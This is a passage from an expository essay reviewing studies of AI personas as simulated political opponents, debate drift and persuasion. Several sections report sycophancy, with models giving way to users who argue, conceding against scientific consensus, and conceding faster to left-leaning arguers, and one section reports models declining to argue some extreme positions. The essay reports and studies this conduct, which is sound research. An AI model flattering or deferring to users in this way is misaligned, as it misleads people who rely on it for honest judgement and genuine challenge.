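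An older experiment, run in late 2023, did include human writers, although it measured persuasion. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans short messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. Eight professional political consultants wrote some of the messages, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In some conditions, the researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican.

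All the consultants were Democrats, so half of their messages argued for the other side, which is what the voter wants from her assistant. GPT-4 did better on these right-leaning positions. Its messages written in the voice of the reader's own party beat the consultants' by 4.9 points out of 100 when arguing for deportations, 5.9 against vaccine mandates, and 6.7 for the claim that elections are rigged. There was no significant difference on the left-leaning positions. The consultants may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. That would explain the result even if GPT-4 isn't remarkable, but it would also be a reason to ask a model. However, the comparison uses only three human messages per position, and a message can persuade people without resembling what believers think.

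Readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46 percent of the time, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that it rarely came across as a member of the group. The figure is weak evidence of that, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to leave out anything that would reveal its party, and half of the role-played messages argued against that party's usual position. For example, a message written as a Republican could oppose deportations and never mention the party. Readers were no better at telling people from machines. About 22 percent of guesses about GPT-4's messages named an AI as the author, compared with 25 percent among participants who had read only human messages.

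### Whose views default answers leave out

A voter who asks for the case against a rent cap has already chosen which view to hear about. But often people just ask what to think about it and get a default answer. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the views people hold are represented in such default answers.

The OvertonBench benchmark has 60 questions, of which 15 are political and the rest cover topics such as work, religion and family. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three questions. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements, and a program used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. An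 answer counted as covering a group if the group's members gave it an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented").

On average, the models covered 35 to 41 percent of the groups, and 22 to 36 percent on the political questions. Even a user who read all eight answers to each question would have found only 69 percent of the groups covered by at least one of them.

The low scores partly reflect how finely the program divided people. About 60 participants answered each question, and on gay conversion therapy the program sorted them into 13 groups. Three of the models covered only two of these groups, for a score of 15 percent, but those two groups contained 82 percent of the participants. The other eleven must have had about one person each, and it seems reasonable for a model's answer to leave out a view held by one person in sixty.

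Weighting each group by its size removes most of this problem, but the average still rises only to 48 percent. Gun control is the clearest case of a real failure. Seven of the eight models covered none of the six groups, not even the 61 percent of participants who wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. OpenAI's o4-mini covered that group and a small one with mixed views. One possible explanation is that an answer that gives every position a cautious sentence leaves everyone feeling unrepresented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest a different one, that people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents them.

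The results can't be used to tell whether default answers neglect conservatives more than liberals, because the groups were based on voting patterns rather than party. Larger groups felt only slightly better represented than smaller ones. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that any benchmark of this kind can measure coverage only of the views it collects. If none of the 60 people answering a question held a certain view, leaving it out didn't lower a model's score.

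The eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how people would rate three newer models' answers to the political questions. The predicted scores were 35 percent for Grok 4, 33 percent for GPT-5.1 and 19 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, below all the older models. Such predictions had matched the human ranking of models well, but had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10 points.

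The user can make coverage worse without meaning to. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, researchers broke real online discussions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. They report that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed what she believed, and they attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user without being given a good reason. The voter should therefore ask about the rent cap before mentioning that she likes it.

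OvertonBench and PARETO tested different models on different questions, so their scores aren't comparable. Together, though, they suggest that a model could often write what its default answer leaves out, if asked. On issue after issue, GPT 5.4 wrote a case that conservatives approved of, but they liked its default answers much less.

### Positions that models would not argue for

Asking a model works only if it will write what the user asks for. Each issue in PARETO had two sides with wide public support. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) looked at more extreme positions, using 27 models from eight providers.

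Azzopardi and Moshfeghi used the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 propositions that places people on two scales, from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social questions. They gave each model eight personas at the extremes of these scales and had it write a short essay on each proposition. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated how strongly each essay agreed or disagreed with the proposition. Its ratings matched the researchers' on 90 percent of a sample of 248 essays. The researchers then plotted the positions each model reached on the two scales and measured the share of the plot that those positions enclosed. They call this the model's political Overton window.

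The models' windows covered from less than 1 percent to 67 percent of the map, and only seven models covered more than half. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right. They also fell short when told to be economically right-wing and socially liberal, which is roughly the libertarian corner of the map, so many of these models would have struggled to write as Caplan. Most had no trouble arguing for left-wing, socially liberal positions, where their default answers also tended to fall.

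These results are already dated, and newer models tended to have wider windows. Meta's models went from covering 2 percent of the map with Llama 2 to 51 percent with Llama 4, and OpenAI's went from 24 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 63 percent with GPT-5 mini. Newer models' default answers had often moved further left over the same period, so a model could argue for a wider range of positions than its predecessor even though its default was further from some of them.

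A wide window means only that a model took the positions it was told to take. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi did not assess how well the essays argued for those positions. Finding out whether libertarians would accept an essay as a statement of their own view would require showing it to them.

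## How closely do simulated opponents resemble real ones?

The voter can also ask the assistant to play someone who opposes the rent cap. If she types "You are a conservative landlord. Argue with me," it replies in the first person as a landlord who has a mortgage and feels wronged. The landlord is a persona, a character that a model is instructed to speak as. She can ask him about tenants, taxes or people like her, which she can't do with a page of arguments. But his answers can also be wrong about more things. He may argue well against the cap and still express a set of other opinions that hardly any real landlord holds.

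Most of the evidence comes from social scientists looking for a cheap substitute for survey respondents. They ask AI personas questions that real people have already answered and compare the answers. These tests are good for detecting when a persona's opinions differ from those of real people, but they reveal little about how a persona argues.

### From a label to a life story

The quickest way to make a persona is to give the model a label, such as "You are a Republican". Researchers often add age, race, education and income, as a list or a short biography. A backstory is a longer, first-person account of an invented person's life, placed in the prompt before the questions. The most laborious method is to interview a real person and give the model the transcript.

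Demographic labels are risky because of how models learn. Someone who complains online about the cost of a new roof doesn't usually state his race, age and party. When a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider describing it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that a label therefore tends to produce what outsiders think of a group. They add that training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which pushes it towards the group's typical member and away from everyone else in it.

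In 2023, researchers tested whether AI personas more closely resemble the people they portray or other people's imitations of them. The study covered 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4. Participants described their own experiences and opinions, and others imitated them. Asked what it is like to have their identity in America, personas of White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision were closer to the imitations on most measures. One GPT-4 persona with impaired vision, asked about immigration, mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. Using names that suggest a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of identity labels often brought the personas of Black men and women closer to what Black participants wrote. This may be because names appear next to people's own writing more often than identity labels do.

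The results for many other identities were mixed, and none of the 16 was a political party. An answer that resembles an outsider's imitation can still be useful in politics, where outsiders can often write a short statement that the other side accepts. The second problem was much more general, as all four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4's answers tended to fall into only three of the five categories that Wang and colleagues used to sort them. Raising its temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, turned its answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

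### Models' guesses about partisans

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, offer another reason to expect models to caricature opponents. People tend to judge a group by whatever sets it apart. Only about 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, but the worldwide figure is under 2 percent, so people think of the Irish as red-haired. A model might likewise assign Republicans the positions that best distinguish them from Democrats, even if most Republicans don't hold those positions.

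To test this, the researchers used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. One asks about health insurance, on a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance). Respondents had placed themselves on each scale and had also guessed where the two parties stood. Six models made the same guesses. If R and D are the average positions of actual Republicans and Democrats, exaggeration can be written as a number γ:

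guess about Republicans = R + γ(R − D)

An accurate guess has a γ of 0. Human guesses averaged 0.44, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. At these averages, if Democrats actually averaged 3.5 on a question and Republicans 4.5, people would guess about 4.9 for Republicans, GPT-4 about 5.4, and GPT-3.5 about 6.2.

These averages hide large differences between questions. The wording also didn't match, because respondents placed themselves but the guesses were about "the Republican Party", whose leaders and platform may really be further right than its voters. This could explain some of the exaggeration by both people and models, but it doesn't easily explain why the models exaggerated more, since they answered the same question as people.

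The models in this experiment described partisans from the outside. A model asked to speak as a partisan might make different errors, and more information about the person it is simulating might reduce them.

### Backstories and interviews

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave their personas long backstories. They used base models, which have not had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, because they think this training narrows the range of voices a model can produce. To write each backstory, the model answered open-ended interview questions about an invented life, one at a time, with its earlier answers in view. A second model rejected replies that contradicted the story or turned into gibberish. The researchers made about 40,000 backstories this way, gave the invented people a demographic questionnaire, and matched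 them to real survey respondents.

One test used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The researchers compared the personas' answers with the human ones using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, for the two sets to match. With the model Mistral-Small, replacing a list of demographic facts with a long backstory cut the distance from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democratic personas and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republican ones. Republican personas fit worse than Democratic ones with all five base models on this survey. Kang and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models reproduce liberal attitudes more accurately than conservative ones. With Qwen2.5-72B, shorter backstories from an older method fit Republicans better than the long ones did (0.083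 against 0.140).

Here, the personas made from labels were much less partisan than real people. Real partisans rated a party about 1.6 points more favourably when it was their own. With Mistral-Small, the labelled personas showed a difference of only about 0.1 points, and the backstories raised it to just over 1 point. A more elaborate method using GPT-4o, an assistant model, came closer to the real difference but gave answers that were far too uniform. Depending on the model, a label can therefore produce a persona that is too mild or too extreme.

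An invented persona can be plausible without matching any real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, instead used an AI interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each participant and predict their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. The researchers did not give the model the participants' answers to those questions.

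| What the prediction was based on | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Their answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Their interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

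A persona built from demographic facts, including political orientation, did about as well as giving everyone the most popular answer. In a check on 200 participants, its answers matched the real person's 61 percent of the time and those of a simulation given no information about that person 75 percent of the time. A persona built from both interview and survey answers matched the real person 73 percent of the time and the uninformed simulation 64 percent of the time. A fifth of the interview was enough for most of the gain, with 67.1 percent accuracy. Park told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that interviews contain people's idiosyncrasies, so models generalise from race less often.

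Even so, the personas were too ideological. The average correlation between attitudes and place on the left-right scale was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for the demographic personas and 0.38 for the personas with interviews and survey answers. However, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right, which suggests a poor fit for conservatives isn't inevitable.

### The exaggeration persists in current models

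Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested GPT-6.1-Sol, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 against American surveys. Each persona had a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the gap between the people they represented. Personas within each party were also more alike than the real respondents. GPT-6.1-Sol was the worst in both respects, and the spread of its answers within a party was only 41 percent of the spread among real people. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made those answers more consistent with each other, and it was tested on only one survey. Still, the study gives no sign that better models have solved the problem.

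The personas' opinions were also too consistent across issues. Their answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. In this respect, almost all the personas resembled people who follow politics closely. Political scientists have long known that it is mainly these people who hold a consistent ideology, while most citizens form their views issue by issue.

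Jeoung and colleagues found that warning models against stereotyping and asking them for reasons reduced a measure of stereotyping in most of their models. Bang and colleagues found that such instructions mostly made the answers more random, as did added backstories. With these and similar remedies, Qwen's personas changed sides 15 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people who answered the same questions ten days apart. It helped to give each persona lasting departures from its party's line, for example by making a strong Democrat "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than most people who share his politics. This worked well on Qwen and Gemma, but the results for GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed.

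Simulated answers also vary too little outside party politics. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared 14,000 simulated respondents with real ones on nine questions about topics such as trust, inequality and immigration. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 30 percent of human replies, but about 46 percent of replies from Gemini and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's personas were also much more positive about immigrants than real people were, while Gemini's were somewhat more negative.

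Some details in a persona distort its answers more than others. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned real survey responses into full personas, with a party, a past vote and lists of the people and groups each one loved or hated. They then removed these details in stages. The full personas overstated affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other, by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. Removing the lists of loves and hates brought the warmth gap down to its real level, but the insults remained. They became less common only after the researchers also removed the party label, and by then the warmth gap was too small.

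The detailed results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but three others, including GPT-5.4-mini, behaved similarly. Michailidis and colleagues suspect the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A man may tell a pollster that he can't stand Democrats and then not think about them for a month, but his persona's instructions include that statement every time it answers. Adding a love of soccer to the personas didn't make them less partisan.

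Personas also respond oddly to new information. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) simulated 526 voters who had taken part in a 2019 deliberation event. The real voters became slightly less hostile to the other party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After a balanced briefing on the issues, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, by 0.50 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's became less hostile by 1.04, about five times the human change. The comparison is inexact because the real voters had deliberated as well as reading a briefing. Most oddly, GPT-5.1's personas became less hostile by 0.75 points when the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess.

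Some models hardly take on a persona's politics. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, told models to answer 200 yes-or-no questions from the left or from the right. Most, including GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers, though GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did change theirs. Showing the models a few sample answers from one side worked better, mainly on economic questions. But when the researchers reversed the wording, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved in the wrong direction. The researchers did not compare the answers with real people's, so their results can't show whether the models that did move went too far. The results do show that a user who asks for a conservative may get something close to the model's default answer.

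### What a distorted opponent does to one user

None of these experiments tested how a persona affects a voter who is still deciding, so we can only infer the effect. Suppose she believes that people who oppose the rent cap don't care about poor tenants. Learning that her neighbour supports rent subsidies would correct her. But a persona created from the label "conservative landlord" is likely to oppose them, since opposition to such spending is part of what distinguishes conservatives from liberals. She would keep her prejudice and believe she had checked it. If the persona also calls people on her side selfish, she may conclude that her neighbour thinks so too.

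Flattening is harder to notice because each persona may be realistic on its own, and the problem shows only when she asks for several. If she asks for five opponents of the cap and all of them talk about property rights, she may reasonably conclude that her opponents are united. She would miss the ones who might accept a weaker cap, or who would drop their objection if the city helped with repairs. Asking how opponents' views differ may work better than asking for five opponents. Bang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues in which models described the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulated it.

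She could also describe the neighbour in detail. The interview results suggest that this would help, but a paragraph wouldn't be enough. Anyone who knows him well enough to give fifteen minutes' worth of his opinions could probably ask him about the rent cap directly.

Without a persona, voters often rely on their own idea of their opponents, which is also exaggerated. Kang and colleagues took two of their tests from research on such errors. Braley and colleagues found that partisans overestimated how willing the other side was to subvert democracy, and Moore-Berg and colleagues found that partisans exaggerated how harshly the other side judged them. The human guesses that Jeoung and colleagues used can be compared with the current personas. If people exaggerate both parties equally, a γ of 0.44 makes the gap they imagine 1 + 2 × 0.44, or about 1.9, times the real one. That is within the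 range of 1.4 to 2.2 that Bang and colleagues found for the personas. The questions and tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives no reason to think that a persona made from a label would be much more accurate than the voter's own guess.

The persona is also unlikely to reveal her mistake, because she and the persona tend to err in the same direction. A real neighbour may be an unusual landlord, and talking to him won't tell her what most landlords think. But when he says he wants the city to help with the rent, she learns that at least one opponent of the cap holds that view.

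## Do simulated opponents keep disagreeing as the conversation goes on?

Suppose the voter describes her neighbour so well that the persona's first reply could have come from him. She answers that landlords can absorb the cost of the cap. The real neighbour would bring up his mortgage again, but the persona may tell her she has a point and, a few turns later, help her write a letter to the newspaper supporting the cap. She would then lose the resistance that makes a live opponent more useful than a leaflet.

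Disagreement can fade in a staged debate, where the personas move towards each other's views while the user just reads. It can also fade when the user argues with the assistant directly and the assistant gives in.

### Drift in staged debates

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, giving each character their party's usual views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each character then became an agent, a model that speaks as one participant in a conversation. The researchers told another "default" agent only that it was an American, so that its answers would show the model's leanings when it wasn't assigned a party.

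A Republican, a Democrat and the default agent then took turns debating one topic. At each turn, the model received the speaker's life story, the topic and the conversation so far, and wrote the next reply. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. No agent could see these ratings, which were left out of the conversation. The researchers ran 40 debates on each topic and averaged the results.

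The default agent's ratings stayed where they were, and the partisan agents' ratings moved towards them. On guns, racism and climate change, the default agent leaned towards the Democratic view, and the Republican agents' ratings moved a long way in that direction. Most of the movement came in the first round.

The simulated partisans still drifted in the same direction when the researchers removed the default agent, so they weren't simply being persuaded by it. Even two simulated Republicans talking to each other became more moderate. People seem to do the opposite. In an English study that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, voters who discussed policy only with supporters of their own party became more polarised.

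In a final experiment, the researchers changed the model but kept the life stories the same. They asked a Republican agent 100 political questions, collected 2,000 answers, and trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on them. When they reran the debates, all the agents, including the Democrats, had moved towards the Republican view.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the agents' private ratings may not match their statements in the debate, which are all a user would see. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, dealt with the second problem by having another model score the agents' statements over ten rounds. They used five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2. The Republican agents again moved towards the Democrats, who stayed close to where they had started, even though the researchers had told both partisans to win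 over a neutral agent and had told only the neutral agent to listen to both sides. Announcing that it was time for closing statements moved the Republicans further still. Unlike Taubenfeld and colleagues, Bandaru and colleagues found that agents of the same party sometimes hardened one another's views.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents, each group played by a single model, discuss government subsidies for electric vehicles. Five agents were strongly in favour, such as a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity, and five were strongly against, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. After each of 20 rounds, the agents filled in a six-item questionnaire that placed them on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). In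 a control condition, they answered the questionnaire 20 times without any discussion.

| Model | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion | Average movement with discussion | Average movement without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

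Every agent stayed on its side when there was no discussion, so the discussion is what reduced the disagreement. Claude Opus 5 was the worst at maintaining disagreement. Only 60 percent of its agents stayed on their original side, a fifth switched sides, and the other fifth presumably finished exactly in the middle. Agents run on GPT-4.1, the oldest model in the table, kept disagreeing, and those that supported subsidies became more extreme.

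With milder personas, such as a rural mechanic who is sceptical of electric cars, Opus 5's agents converged even when they never heard from each other. Some of the apparent persuasion in a staged debate may therefore be the model drifting away from a weakly described character. These results come from three to five runs per model, and the researchers tested the committed personas on only one economic issue.

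Agents can also drift towards other participants rather than the model's default position. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), researchers added extremists to a simulated congressional election, and the other agents moved towards them. The average shift was about 2.8 to 2.9 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. So the outcome of a staged debate can depend on who takes part and which model writes it, as well as the arguments.

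### One writer behind every voice

Suppose the voter asks for a debate between a landlord, a tenant and an economist, and by the end all three favour a cap that rises with inflation. Their agreement gives her less reason to take the cap seriously than agreement among three real people with those backgrounds would, because one model wrote all three parts. Its training was the same each time, and only the description of the speaker and the point in the conversation changed. If the model overrates an argument, it can overrate it as the landlord and again as the economist. The best evidence for this is the retraining experiment, in which changing one model changed every character at once.

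Using models from different companies should help, but it won't make the simulated opponents fully independent. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested how nine models responded to human-written arguments on American controversies. Models from the same family tended to respond to the same arguments, with a median correlation of 0.72. The median was still 0.51 for models from different families, although Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses barely correlated with the others'. Before seeing any arguments, the five models that took the full test nearly always picked the same side on 21 of the 107 issues.

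In one reassuring result, Bandaru and colleagues mixed models within a debate and found that the neutral agent did not side with whichever partisan ran on the same model, so agents apparently don't favour others for sharing their model. Their shared leanings come from similar training, which a user can't see in the transcript.

### Giving way to the user

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots opinions adapted from tweets and found that, in their first replies, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But we can't tell from a single reply whether a model shares the user's opinion or would have agreed with anybody.

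Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, separated the two by having each assistant talk to users on both sides. They chose 38 claims, such as "the death penalty is justified", and had Claude Opus 4.6 play three users: one who supported the claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. Each conversation lasted five turns. In one version, the user asked for the assistant's opinion more and more insistently, while in the other the user argued without ever asking for an opinion.

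Another model then judged whether the assistant's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it, stayed neutral or refused to engage. The researchers classed an assistant as sycophantic on a claim if it agreed with the claim when talking to the supporter and disagreed with it when talking to the opponent. If it took the same side with at least two of the users and never took the other side, they counted that side as its own position.

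| Model | Sycophantic when asked for its opinion | Sycophantic when the user argued | Kept its own position when the user argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 50% | 79% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 61% | 87% | 11% |
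| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 | 66% | 92% | 5% |
| Sabiá-4 | 61% | 92% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 3% |

The median rose from 50 percent to 79 percent when the user argued instead of asking. That is about 1.6 times as high, though the paper's abstract says two to three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most. It appeared fairly independent when asked for its opinion, but it gave way on most topics as soon as the user made a case.

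In one conversation about abortion, a user who supported decriminalisation kept arguing until Claude Opus 4.6 said, "I'll stop playing devil's advocate." That doesn't help a user who wants an opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, argued against whichever side the user took on about a fifth of the topics. This is no more sincere than agreeing with everyone, but it would give users better practice at defending their views.

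The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese, and 11 of the 38 claims concerned Brazil's economy, so the percentages may not apply to American politics. Nogueira works at Maritaca AI, which makes the two Sabiá models, but those did poorly, so the test hardly favours them. The more important limit is that nobody told the assistants to oppose the user. An assistant told to play a stubborn landlord might keep disagreeing for longer.

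How quickly a model starts agreeing also depends on who is arguing. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with four open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from the Qwen and Llama families. Over five turns, the share of arguments the models accepted rose from 40 to 68 percent for progressive positions and from 7 to 27 percent for conservative ones.

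The researchers also had left-leaning and right-leaning users defend the same position for different reasons. Both might oppose a tax increase, for example, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. The models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-leaning user's argument. Elbouanani and colleagues did not test commercial assistants, but if those behave the same way, they would give way faster to the voter who supports the rent cap than to her landlord neighbour. Further training on articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, removed most or all of the gap in two of the models.

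A conversation can also make a model's stance firmer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models role-play 20 political dilemmas, each in four stages. In one dilemma, the model has a daughter who captains a sports team and is afraid to say that she finds a rule unfair. Other models rated how strongly each reply committed to a stance, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 when the models answered a plain political question and 4.47 during the role-play. It peaked at 4.75 in the third stage, where the model faced a deadline and had to say what was not negotiable.

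But nobody argued with the model, which showed the commitment that the scenario called for. The result suggests that the voter could try telling the persona what the landlord stands to lose and what he would never accept. The committed personas in the study of electric vehicle subsidies also kept their positions when left alone. These results don't show whether a persona with such instructions would still disagree after 20 minutes of her arguments.

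### When an opponent should give way

A good opponent can be persuaded. Groups did well on the card puzzle because members changed their answers once the others had convinced them. If the neighbour objects that the cap will stop people from building, and the voter shows him that it exempts new buildings, he should drop that objection. If he also thinks the city shouldn't set his rents, he can admit that she is right about construction and still vote no.

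So a high rate of concession is a fault only if the model concedes for some reason other than the argument. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five models 30 contested questions, with and without a short list of arguments for one side. Without arguments, gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13 percent of the questions. This rose to 60 percent when the arguments were included as a block of text, but fell back to about 20 percent when they were replaced with arguments from other questions. The model was therefore responding to the arguments' content. But the experiment did not compare strong arguments with weak ones, so it doesn't show whether the model responds to an argument's quality or only to its relevance.

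The MILLSTONE benchmark gives a better idea of how easily arguments change models' positions. Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and asked models about each in neutral wording. They showed the models no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time after reading only arguments against it.

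A person with no firm view might do the same after hearing one side. Llama 3.1 405B's response to arguments about the Affordable Care Act is harder to defend. When all the arguments were against the law, the model always opposed it. When they included one in favour, it opposed the law only 7 percent of the time. Perhaps the model favoured the law all along, and one supporting argument was enough to make it return to that view.

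Triedman and Shmatikov also give each model an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. For each set of arguments that reverses the model's usual answer, they multiply the size of the change by a weight: 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for three against one and 1 for one-sided arguments. They then add up and rescale the results. On the full benchmark, scores ran from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. The scores look low because a change that doesn't reverse the answer adds nothing. The weights are debatable because changing sides raises the score most when the arguments are evenly balanced, and such a change could just as well mean that the model had no stable view.

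Other results suggest that models often concede for poor reasons. Nogueira and colleagues found that the simulated user's skill at arguing mattered only when the assistant already held an opposing opinion. If it started out neutral, a weak arguer could persuade it about as easily as a strong one. Some of their assistants also made concessions to users who argued against the scientific consensus on vaccines, climate change or evolution. If an assistant ends up agreeing with both a supporter and an opponent of the same claim, it hasn't challenged at least one of them enough.

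The voter can check this by opening a new conversation, arguing against the cap as forcefully as she argued for it, and seeing whether the assistant concedes again. If it does, its earlier concession is very weak evidence that her argument was good.

### Disagreeing without being dismissive

Making an assistant more stubborn could have a drawback, since people often refuse to listen to an opponent who seems hostile. The alternative is what psychologists call conversational receptiveness, which means wording that shows willingness to engage with the other person's view without conceding to it. Receptive speakers acknowledge what the other person has said, point out where they agree, and hedge their claims. The neighbour would be receptive if he said, "I can see why you're worried about people losing their homes, and I'd like the city to help them. I still think the cap is a mistake."

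Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, separate this from deference, in which the user's view changes the model's own judgement. Their example is a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad:

| | Keeps its own judgement | Defers to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Understands why the user likes the poem, but thinks it has serious flaws | Understands why the user likes the poem, and calls it excellent |
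| Dismissive | Calls the poem bad and says the user is wrong to like it | Just says that it likes the poem |

Common tests of sycophancy can mistake a receptive tone for sycophancy. Isley and colleagues took Reddit posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly and the most popular comment says they did. They had a model rewrite these comments to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 98 percent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic on measures such as validation and positivity. Training a model to score as less sycophantic on those measures might make it ruder without making it more independent.

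Two hundred people then compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to them. For replies that a model had written in the first place, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because these were already fairly receptive. The participants were onlookers guessing how someone else would react. (Isley and colleagues cite other studies in which receptive AI systems reduced affective polarization.)

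To measure deference, the researchers gave models each story twice, once as the user told it and once as a neutral account in the third person. The score can be written as:

deference = (share of cases with less blame in the user's telling) + ½ × (share with equal blame)

A score of 0.5 means that hearing the story from the user made no difference on balance. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49. When the researchers instructed the models to be more receptive, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. At 0.56, the share of cases where the model gave a gentler verdict because the user told the story was 12 percentage points larger than the share where it gave a harsher one.

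Results were better when the model wrote its reply first and then reworded it to sound more receptive without changing the judgement. The replies became much more receptive, while deference stayed at 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. The voter could do something similar by first asking for the landlord's strongest objection to what she has just said, then asking the assistant to put it the way a friendly neighbour would. But Isley and colleagues studied single replies about personal conflicts, and their method may not work in a long political argument.

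### Systems that give the user several voices

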